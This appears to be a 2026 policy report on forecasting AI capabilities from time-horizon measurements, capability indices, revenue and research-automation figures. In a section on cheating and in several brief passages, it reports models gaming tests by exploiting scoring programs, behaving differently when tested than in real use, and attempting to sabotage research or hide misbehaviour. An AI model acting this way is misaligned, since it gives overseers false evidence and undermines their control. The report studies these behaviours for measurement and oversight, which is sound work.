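Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α is the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. For example, if α is 2.8, β is 0.7 and t is in hours, the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon is about four. Those are close to METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026. METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more.

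A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. That task length rose to four minutes with GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes with o1 (December 2024), three hours with GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

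The estimated growth rate depends on where the data start. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days from data since 2024 and 196 days from the full series since 2019. AISI later fitted METR's 80 percent horizons from late 2024 onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

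The older trend forecast poorly. METR estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR's estimate at the time was that horizons doubled every seven months, which implied a little over three hours a year later. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lower bound of the 95 percent interval was above five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated in January 2026 that the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR estimated 12 hours for a model in February and 16 or more for one by May.

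The 89-day estimate came closest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Four months later, the horizon would be 13 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 10 if it doubled every four months, and eight if it doubled every 196 days. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. This is only one model, though, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

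A related measure also rose faster than its trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at models' time horizons on questions they answer without first writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. They roughly estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

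### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose a government wants to know when AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes about 3.4 doublings. The table counts from March 2026. Its last column shows the date if AI systems need a horizon ten times longer, as explained below.

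| Doubling time | Data | Days from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached | Date for a tenfold longer horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 300 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Later readings, since late 2024 | 410 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 660 | January 2028 | October 2029 |

AI would be able to complete the ministers' three-week projects, which take about 120 hours each, 40 to 90 days before the dates forecast for month-long projects. Ministers who start a two-year scheme in December 2026 would therefore finish too late under any of the three doubling times.

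But METR's tasks are easier than most professional work. The people it times are new to each task, and someone who already knows the field can be much faster. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. OpenAI's own records point to a large gap between such tasks and professional work. Its *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours.

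If AI systems need a horizon of 1,670 hours on METR's scale to do a month of ordinary professional work, the doubling time determines whether the scheme opens in time. With a doubling time of 89 days or four months, the capability arrives within 18 months of December 2026, before the scheme opens. With a doubling time of 196 days, it arrives in October 2029, ten months after the scheme opens. Ministers would need to know both the growth rate and the size of the gap between tests and real work.

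### How reliable the horizons are

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for errors in the times people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast date by about five months.

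METR's strongest professionals may have done its hardest tasks. If so, its times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have probably grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not published the data.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a curve that could bend, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' 50 percent horizons crossed this easier range by the end of 2024, and their 80 percent horizons crossed most of it during 2025. Some of the recent fast growth may have come from crossing this range, in which case the shorter doubling times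 would overestimate future growth.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived, that the human sample is small and biased, and that the series is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He is right that time horizons are a poor way to forecast job losses. His objection to the sample matters less for the growth rate, which would be the same if every human time were off by the same factor.

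### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses existing tests, so it can include many more of them. It relies on item-response theory, a method examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the scores. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

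GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90 percent faster than before. That estimate used data up to December 2025, so results from 2026 are a fair test of it. Starting from GPT-5, 15 points a year implies 166 by September 2026, and the slower rate from before April 2024 implies 159. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, close to what the faster rate implies.

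This is the most accurate prediction from any of the three series, although it covers little more than a year. The index is harder for the ministers to use, because nobody knows what score a model needs to complete a three-week project. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many tests. METR's scale is in hours, so a three-week project is easy to place on it.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, the 80 percent horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees with the later readings of METR's data. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes the relationship holds for much longer tasks,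 because METR had measured no 80 percent horizon above about four hours when the rule was drawn up.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. This is a good reason to distrust claims that progress is exponential or that one model was a bigger leap than another. It matters less for predicting a date, which requires a scale that includes the target and a steady relationship between that scale and time.

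### The UK institute's cyber series

AISI has pooled results across developers by testing the models itself, without waiting for filings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, it gives combined results, so readers can follow the general trend but not every model's scores.

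Some of the report's findings are single comparisons, which can't be extended into a forecast. For example, AISI found that non-experts are almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. To measure a trend, AISI would have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models. At the end of July 2026, AISI's home page still led with the first edition of the report.

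The cyber series is better suited to forecasting, and AISI has updated it since the report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes tests in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained computer systems. To measure task length, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results are comparable over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

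In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would have to double almost five times to reach an eight-hour working day. A model would reach eight hours around January 2029 at the November rate, or around September 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The forecast from February's trend was therefore probably more than a year too late, although six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon and Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little below the trend.

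AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate was a stable description of the past. The check could not reveal that the next two models would break the trend. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence does not establish when AI will reach a particular threshold. AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

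### When tests run out of difficult tasks

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that tests saturate quickly partly because the easiest and hardest questions in a typical test are closer in difficulty than its designers think. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, took about 14 months to saturate. The best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had replaced the problem set in June after finding errors, so the two scores come from slightly different tests.

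Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, a curve that puts 50 percent success at 10 hours may fit the data almost as well as one that puts it at 60. METR's January update increased its tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to only 31, and its 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

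AISI had a similar problem. It kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit makes progress look slower, because it leaves out a growing part of what new models can do. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and finds that recent models gain the most from the extra tokens.

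Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If four professionals each attempted 30 tasks that take a working month, they would need about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Models might have improved beyond the range of these tasks before the timing was finished. Testers can instead ask experts to estimate the times, which is quicker but less reliable.

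Adding tasks can also change the scores of old models. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, then revised it to three hours and 34 minutes in its January table. A forecaster who compared one model's old figure with the next model's new one would mistake part of this revision for progress. Running older models on the new tasks too, as METR did for the most important models, avoids this error.

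METR released another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

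### A measure that doesn't saturate so quickly

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of series, which tracks its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity expresses the loss described earlier in another form. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity can keep improving long after scores on a question-and-answer test have levelled off near the maximum.

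The series would have been a poor guide to recent progress on its own. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose about 90-fold, from four minutes to about six hours. The gains came mostly from post-training, which perplexity does not measure. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, though OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

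Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so one company's perplexity per token is not comparable with another's. A government could avoid this by asking each company for its model's loss per character on the same text. The government would have to keep the text secret until the test, since a model trained on it would score too well.

### How cheating changes the result

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, for example by finding the scoring program and submitting whatever it accepts. METR uses automated searches to look for this and has several people review the suspicious attempts. The choice of how to count these attempts can affect the result more than the model's ability does.

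In June 2026 METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between 11 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress, so two companies reporting honestly could publish results that far apart for the same model if they counted cheating differently.

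Counting cheating as failure is the better rule for the ministers, because an employer gets nothing from a project that only appears finished. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, so this rule can understate its ability. The simplest solution is for companies to report the number of successes, failures and cheated attempts for each task length, and for the forecasting office to calculate the horizon the same way for every company.

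### What filed results would add

Results for unreleased models would be the most useful addition. From August to October 2026, METR examined data inside Anthropic, including test results for unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

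The difference between the two figures has little effect on a forecast date. Progress that would have taken three years at the old pace takes 21 months at 1.7 times that pace and 19 months at 1.9 times. The unreleased models were more useful for showing whether the faster pace continued. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the internal results show it did, while someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. AISI faced the same uncertainty in May, and filings from OpenAI and Anthropic might have settled it sooner.

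Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October. The July model was still unreleased when METR reported on 5 November, so a filing at the end of training would have given the government more than three months' notice of the model's results.

METR had doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government that could demand the evidence would not depend on what a company agreed to publish.

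Filings could also fill gaps in the public series. METR has limited staff and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Companies test their models repeatedly during development. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A government that received results only at release could miss changes of this size.

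Companies would have to use the same test conditions for their results to be comparable. A filing should state how many tokens the model could use, what tools it had, and how many attempts it made at each task.

The choice of tests is a bigger problem. If one company files scores on five tests and another on five different ones, item-response theory cannot place their models on one scale unless other models have been scored on tests from both sets. A government could require every company to run a few shared tests. It would have to keep replacing them, and to run each new test alongside the old one for a while to keep the series continuous. If the shared tests lasted 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, officials would have to start work on the next set almost as soon as they introduced the current one.

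Even identical tests can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

The ministers also care about office work, much of which no program can score. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but the method is harder to apply where success is unclear or takes months to appear. Scores on automatically graded tests may therefore improve well before AI can do the office work the ministers want to forecast. To measure the gap, companies would have to file results graded by people, such as the share of reports or software projects that a manager accepted without major changes. No reporting rule now in force requires this.

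## What deployment, revenue and research-automation figures add

Customers judge AI work when they decide whether to keep paying for it, so sales figures might supply some of the human judgment that automatically scored tests lack. A developer's own use of a model could show a capability before the public has access to it. If AI systems are taking over AI research, progress may soon speed up, and forecasts based on past trends would then give dates that are too late. Companies published figures on all three in 2026, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November added detailed accounts.

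### What revenue measures

Companies often quote *run-rate revenue*, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year, typically one month's sales multiplied by 12. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) lists Anthropic's run rate as $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion in late May 2026. But Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). When sales grow this fast, the run rate at the end of a year can be twice the year's revenue, so mixing the two in one series would distort a forecast.

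Anthropic's quarterly revenue in 2026 rose 2.5-fold from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then 1.5-fold to $17.0 billion. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget that monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September.

Test scores kept rising quickly, both on the Epoch index and inside Anthropic, while revenue growth slowed. A forecaster who took revenue as a sign of capability would have wrongly concluded that progress was stalling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on customers who disliked several Claude models and were impressed by Astra. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says demand for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its other products may be close to saturation. Adding up revenue from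 every developer would at least remove the effect of customers switching between them.

Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall. In the first half of 2026, 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used its models. In September it released Opus 5.5, which it says cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent. At that price, customers could run about two-thirds more tasks without any change in Anthropic's revenue.

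Revenue also depends on the supply of computing power. Anthropic says customers want more than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Any rise in its revenue therefore partly reflects how many chips it managed to rent. The number of tasks customers completed, broken down by type of work, would be more useful to a forecaster than revenue.

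### How far adoption lags behind capability

Anthropic's biggest customers take up new models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Even so, sales come after a release, which comes after internal tests. Claude Code launched publicly in mid-2025 and took about six months to reach $1 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic's fastest monthly growth came in February 2026, more than half a year after the launch.

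Adoption across the economy is slower. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18 percent to 22 percent in eight months, with the survey question unchanged. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI. A time horizon that doubles every four months would double 14 times in the same period.

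The survey counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm that runs thousands of agents, so it misses increases in use by firms that already use AI. Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from existing customers. Customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, while total revenue over the past 12 months is about 13 times the previous year's. If both figures cover the same kinds of customers, existing buyers account for roughly 70 percent of current revenue. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

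Deployment figures more often confirm that a capability exists than predict its arrival, but they can still help correct a forecast. If tests show that AI can complete three-week projects but a year later few employers are paying for AI to do such work, the tests probably overstated what the systems can do in a real office.

These figures also help the ministers estimate how long after a capability arrives people start losing work. If employers take two years to put a new system to use, a scheme begun on the day the capability arrives would still open in time. But averages are a poor guide to the first occupations affected. Programming firms adopted agents much faster than the economy-wide Census figures would suggest, and the ministers can't assume that accountants will have longer than programmers did.

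### Research automation inside the companies

The best data on research automation are voluntary, because laws that require reports on internal use do not require standard figures. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues note Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. By September, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code. Because this share is already close to 100 percent, it can show little further change.

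Another Anthropic measure has more room to grow. Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share was under 1 percent in February 2026, about 1 percent in March and 26 percent in August.

Shares like this often follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (here, the ratio of work Claude led to work it didn't) grow by a constant factor each month. The odds grew about 35-fold in five months, from 1:99 to roughly 1:3. If that continued, Claude would have led half of the work by about October 2026 and 90 percent by about January 2027. Sarma and colleagues advise that once the share reaches half, officials should revisit any plan that assumes a distant date. A curve drawn through two points is unreliable, especially since Anthropic probably gave Claude the easiest work first.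 But a government that received this figure every month would know by now whether the October projection was right.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose AI does 26 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then takes 74 percent as long, so it is only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 50 percent of the work to double the pace this way. Research could be at most 10 times as fast if AI did 90 percent of the work, and 20 times as fast at 95 percent, so the last few percentage points add far more speed than the first 26.

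*Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly warns that a single task only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress even when AI does nearly everything else. Once AI could do that task too, progress might speed up dramatically while the automation figures barely changed.

The 1.35-fold limit also means that automation of whole projects can't explain the full speedup, since METR estimates that Anthropic's test scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The rest may come from larger computing budgets, or from AI helping with work that people still lead. METR's interval includes two, so it's unclear whether the pace has doubled.

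### Why the companies' figures can't be combined

Other developers publish different measures.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Approved code written by AI |
| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude leads |
| Google | 50%, reported in early 2026 | New code generated by AI |
| OpenAI | 46% in October 2026 | Research tasks of two to four hours that its agents complete |

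Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated the most research. OpenAI's figure measures how often agents succeed at a task, and a company could have a high success rate while giving agents very little of its work. OpenAI also says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, but that doesn't measure how much of the work is automated.

Two companies that report AI's share of code may count it differently. Suppose AI writes 80 code changes with 10 lines each, and people write 20 changes with 200 lines each. AI's share is 80 percent of the changes but only 17 percent of the lines. Both figures are correct, but a government that averaged one company's share of changes with another's share of lines would get a meaningless result.

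Companies also have reasons to bias their answers. They might understate automation for fear that the government will intervene, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. A company selling shares or coding agents might prefer to overstate it. If a company keeps its definition and its bias constant, its figures over time still show how fast automation is changing. To compare companies, a government would have to write the definitions itself.

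### The figures governments could collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments:

- AI systems' scores on research tasks
- comparisons between people, AI systems and mixed teams
- tests of whether oversight catches a model told to sabotage research
- tests for misaligned behaviour
- the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance

Two of the measures come from staff surveys on how much AI speeds up work and influences high-stakes decisions. Three come from records of daily research and cover how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-produced work, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. The remaining four describe the organisation: the number and performance of researchers, the distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending, and the actions AI systems are allowed to take without approval.

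The paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting for four of these, possibly as industry totals, although a total would hide the fastest company's figures.

| Metric | What a company would report | Use in a forecast | What else could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers on how AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | Changes the probability that progress will soon accelerate | Staff playing down AI's role |
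| AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Changes the probability of a pause or delay | More agents running, or better detection |
| Compute distribution | Compute used for each stage of training, for experiments, for internal agents and for customers | Updates the training trend and shows whether agents are doing more research | Customer demand, or more efficient methods |
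| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | Helps estimate how strongly progress responds to research labour | Larger training runs, or chip prices |

Forecasters could use Bayes' rule to update on reports of AI use in high-stakes decisions. Suppose an office puts the chance of an acceleration within two years at 10 percent, or odds of 1:9. It has also judged in advance that staff are four times as likely to adopt AI recommendations on research priorities without changes if an acceleration is near as if it is not. If companies then report that staff are doing this, the odds rise to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. This metric bears most directly on the choice of research priorities, which may be the last bottleneck to be automated.

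Subversion incidents are weak evidence of how capable AI is, and the paper treats them mainly as a sign that research needs more oversight. In a forecast, they are most useful for estimating delays. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Companies should report incidents per thousand hours of agent work, because the raw number will grow simply as they run more agents.

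Capital share should be read alongside the compute distribution because it does not show what the compute is used for. A company that spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. If it raises compute spending to $14 billion and other spending stays the same, the share rises to 87.5 percent, whether the added money pays for thousands of AI researchers or one very large training run.

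As the paper acknowledges, many of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators because they measure automation that has already happened. They can still give warning of its effects, since faster research takes time to produce better public models.

The list of four leaves out compute efficiency, although exact efficiency figures would narrow the worked forecast more than exact compute figures would. The paper rates efficiency as less commercially sensitive than compute distribution, so companies might object less to reporting it. A government that wants forecasts should add efficiency to the list.

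Chan and colleagues' September paper has indicators of whether a runaway acceleration is possible and whether one has started, and a third group on oversight and loss of control. A forecasting office has less need of the third group, which includes how companies decide to use a system more widely internally. The indicators of whether an acceleration is possible include how far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back. This evidence is the most useful to the ministers, because by the time an acceleration shows up in the figures, there may be only months left.

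### Returns to research effort

The most important unknown in judging whether a runaway acceleration is possible is r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues' condition for continued acceleration, r above one, comes from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software supplies more labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one.

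The central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, come from three areas of AI research. Averaged over those areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start. But the 90 percent intervals for r run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

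Suppose a capability is six doublings away when AI takes over all the research, the first doubling takes four and a half months, and nothing else limits progress. The capability arrives in 15 months with the average estimates, in 27 months if r is exactly one, and in 39 months if λ is 0.8 and β is one. A scheme that takes two years to set up, started on the day AI takes over the research, would open nine months late in the first case, three months early in the second and 15 months early in the third.

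Spending data would help because existing estimates measure research labour crudely, for example by counting the people who publish papers in a field, which leaves out AI agents. Computing budgets also grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to labour may have come from compute. Correcting for this would lower r. Other corrections could raise it, such as including gains from post-training, which most estimates leave out.

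Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total headcount grew only about 2.7-fold in the year to September. A model that explained the company's progress by headcount alone would attribute to staff some of the progress that came from compute. The breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues ask for would let an analyst separate the two.

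### What Anthropic's stock-market listing revealed

Anthropic had to disclose some of its spending in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must give investors before listing in the United States. It filed the statement on 26 October, added the third quarter in an amended version a week later, and went public in November.

Anthropic's computing budget is growing fast. Its accounts put compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and $18.8 billion over the first nine months, so the third quarter cost about $9.9 billion, more than the previous two quarters together. In the first half, serving customers took at most 27 percent of the spending, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides that money, so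 readers can't tell from the accounts how much of it pays for AI agents doing research.

Anthropic's spending commitments are more useful for looking ahead. It has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The amount due in those 12 months is about 1.8 times annualized third-quarter spending, which gives a rough indication of how much larger Anthropic's computing budget will be, well before the chips are running.

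These figures are an uncertain guide to how much compute Anthropic will use to train models. It can end some of the contracts, including one with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027. It could also use the capacity to serve customers instead. The number of chips the money buys will also depend on prices.

Securities filings are a better source on spending than safety filings because companies follow common accounting rules, an outside auditor checks their annual accounts, and investors can sue over serious misstatements. However, quarterly figures usually don't get a full audit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, does not vouch for a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy. An audit of the accounts also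 doesn't cover the claim that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the company's code.

These filings are not always early, either. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in mid-August that Anthropic was telling prospective investors its second-quarter revenue had risen at least 14-fold in a year. The public filing came ten weeks later. The third-quarter figures came faster, 33 days after the quarter ended.

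Securities filings are a poor substitute for reports to a safety regulator as a source of information on capabilities, because a company's accounts need not include comparable test results or algorithmic efficiency. The filings also can't yet be pooled across frontier developers. Anthropic is the first standalone frontier developer to list, OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, and Google's AI costs are included in the accounts of a much larger company. A government could fill the gap by asking every frontier developer, listed or not, for the same quarterly breakdown of research spending. Most already have the records, since they have to track compute and staff costs for their own budgets.

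## How accurate forecasts made from such data have been

Several groups forecast AI progress from public test scores, compute estimates and revenue figures, and enough time has passed to check many of their forecasts. The best of them predicted the next year's test scores fairly well but that year's revenue badly. Nobody can yet check forecasts of when general AI will arrive, and forecasters disagree by decades about the date.

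### Forecasts of test scores

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people, some of them experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics and the rest generalist superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI tests and competitions, the experts had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 25 percent, and the superforecasters 10 percent. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

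The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but across all 38 questions it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Still, a forecasting office that uses filings should have to beat a trend line drawn through public data.

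The institute now also runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at frontier developers. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer new questions every month.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader commented that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14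 percent would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the best score among many models includes some luck. The forecast was probably too low, but it would take a test with several hundred problems to show by how much.

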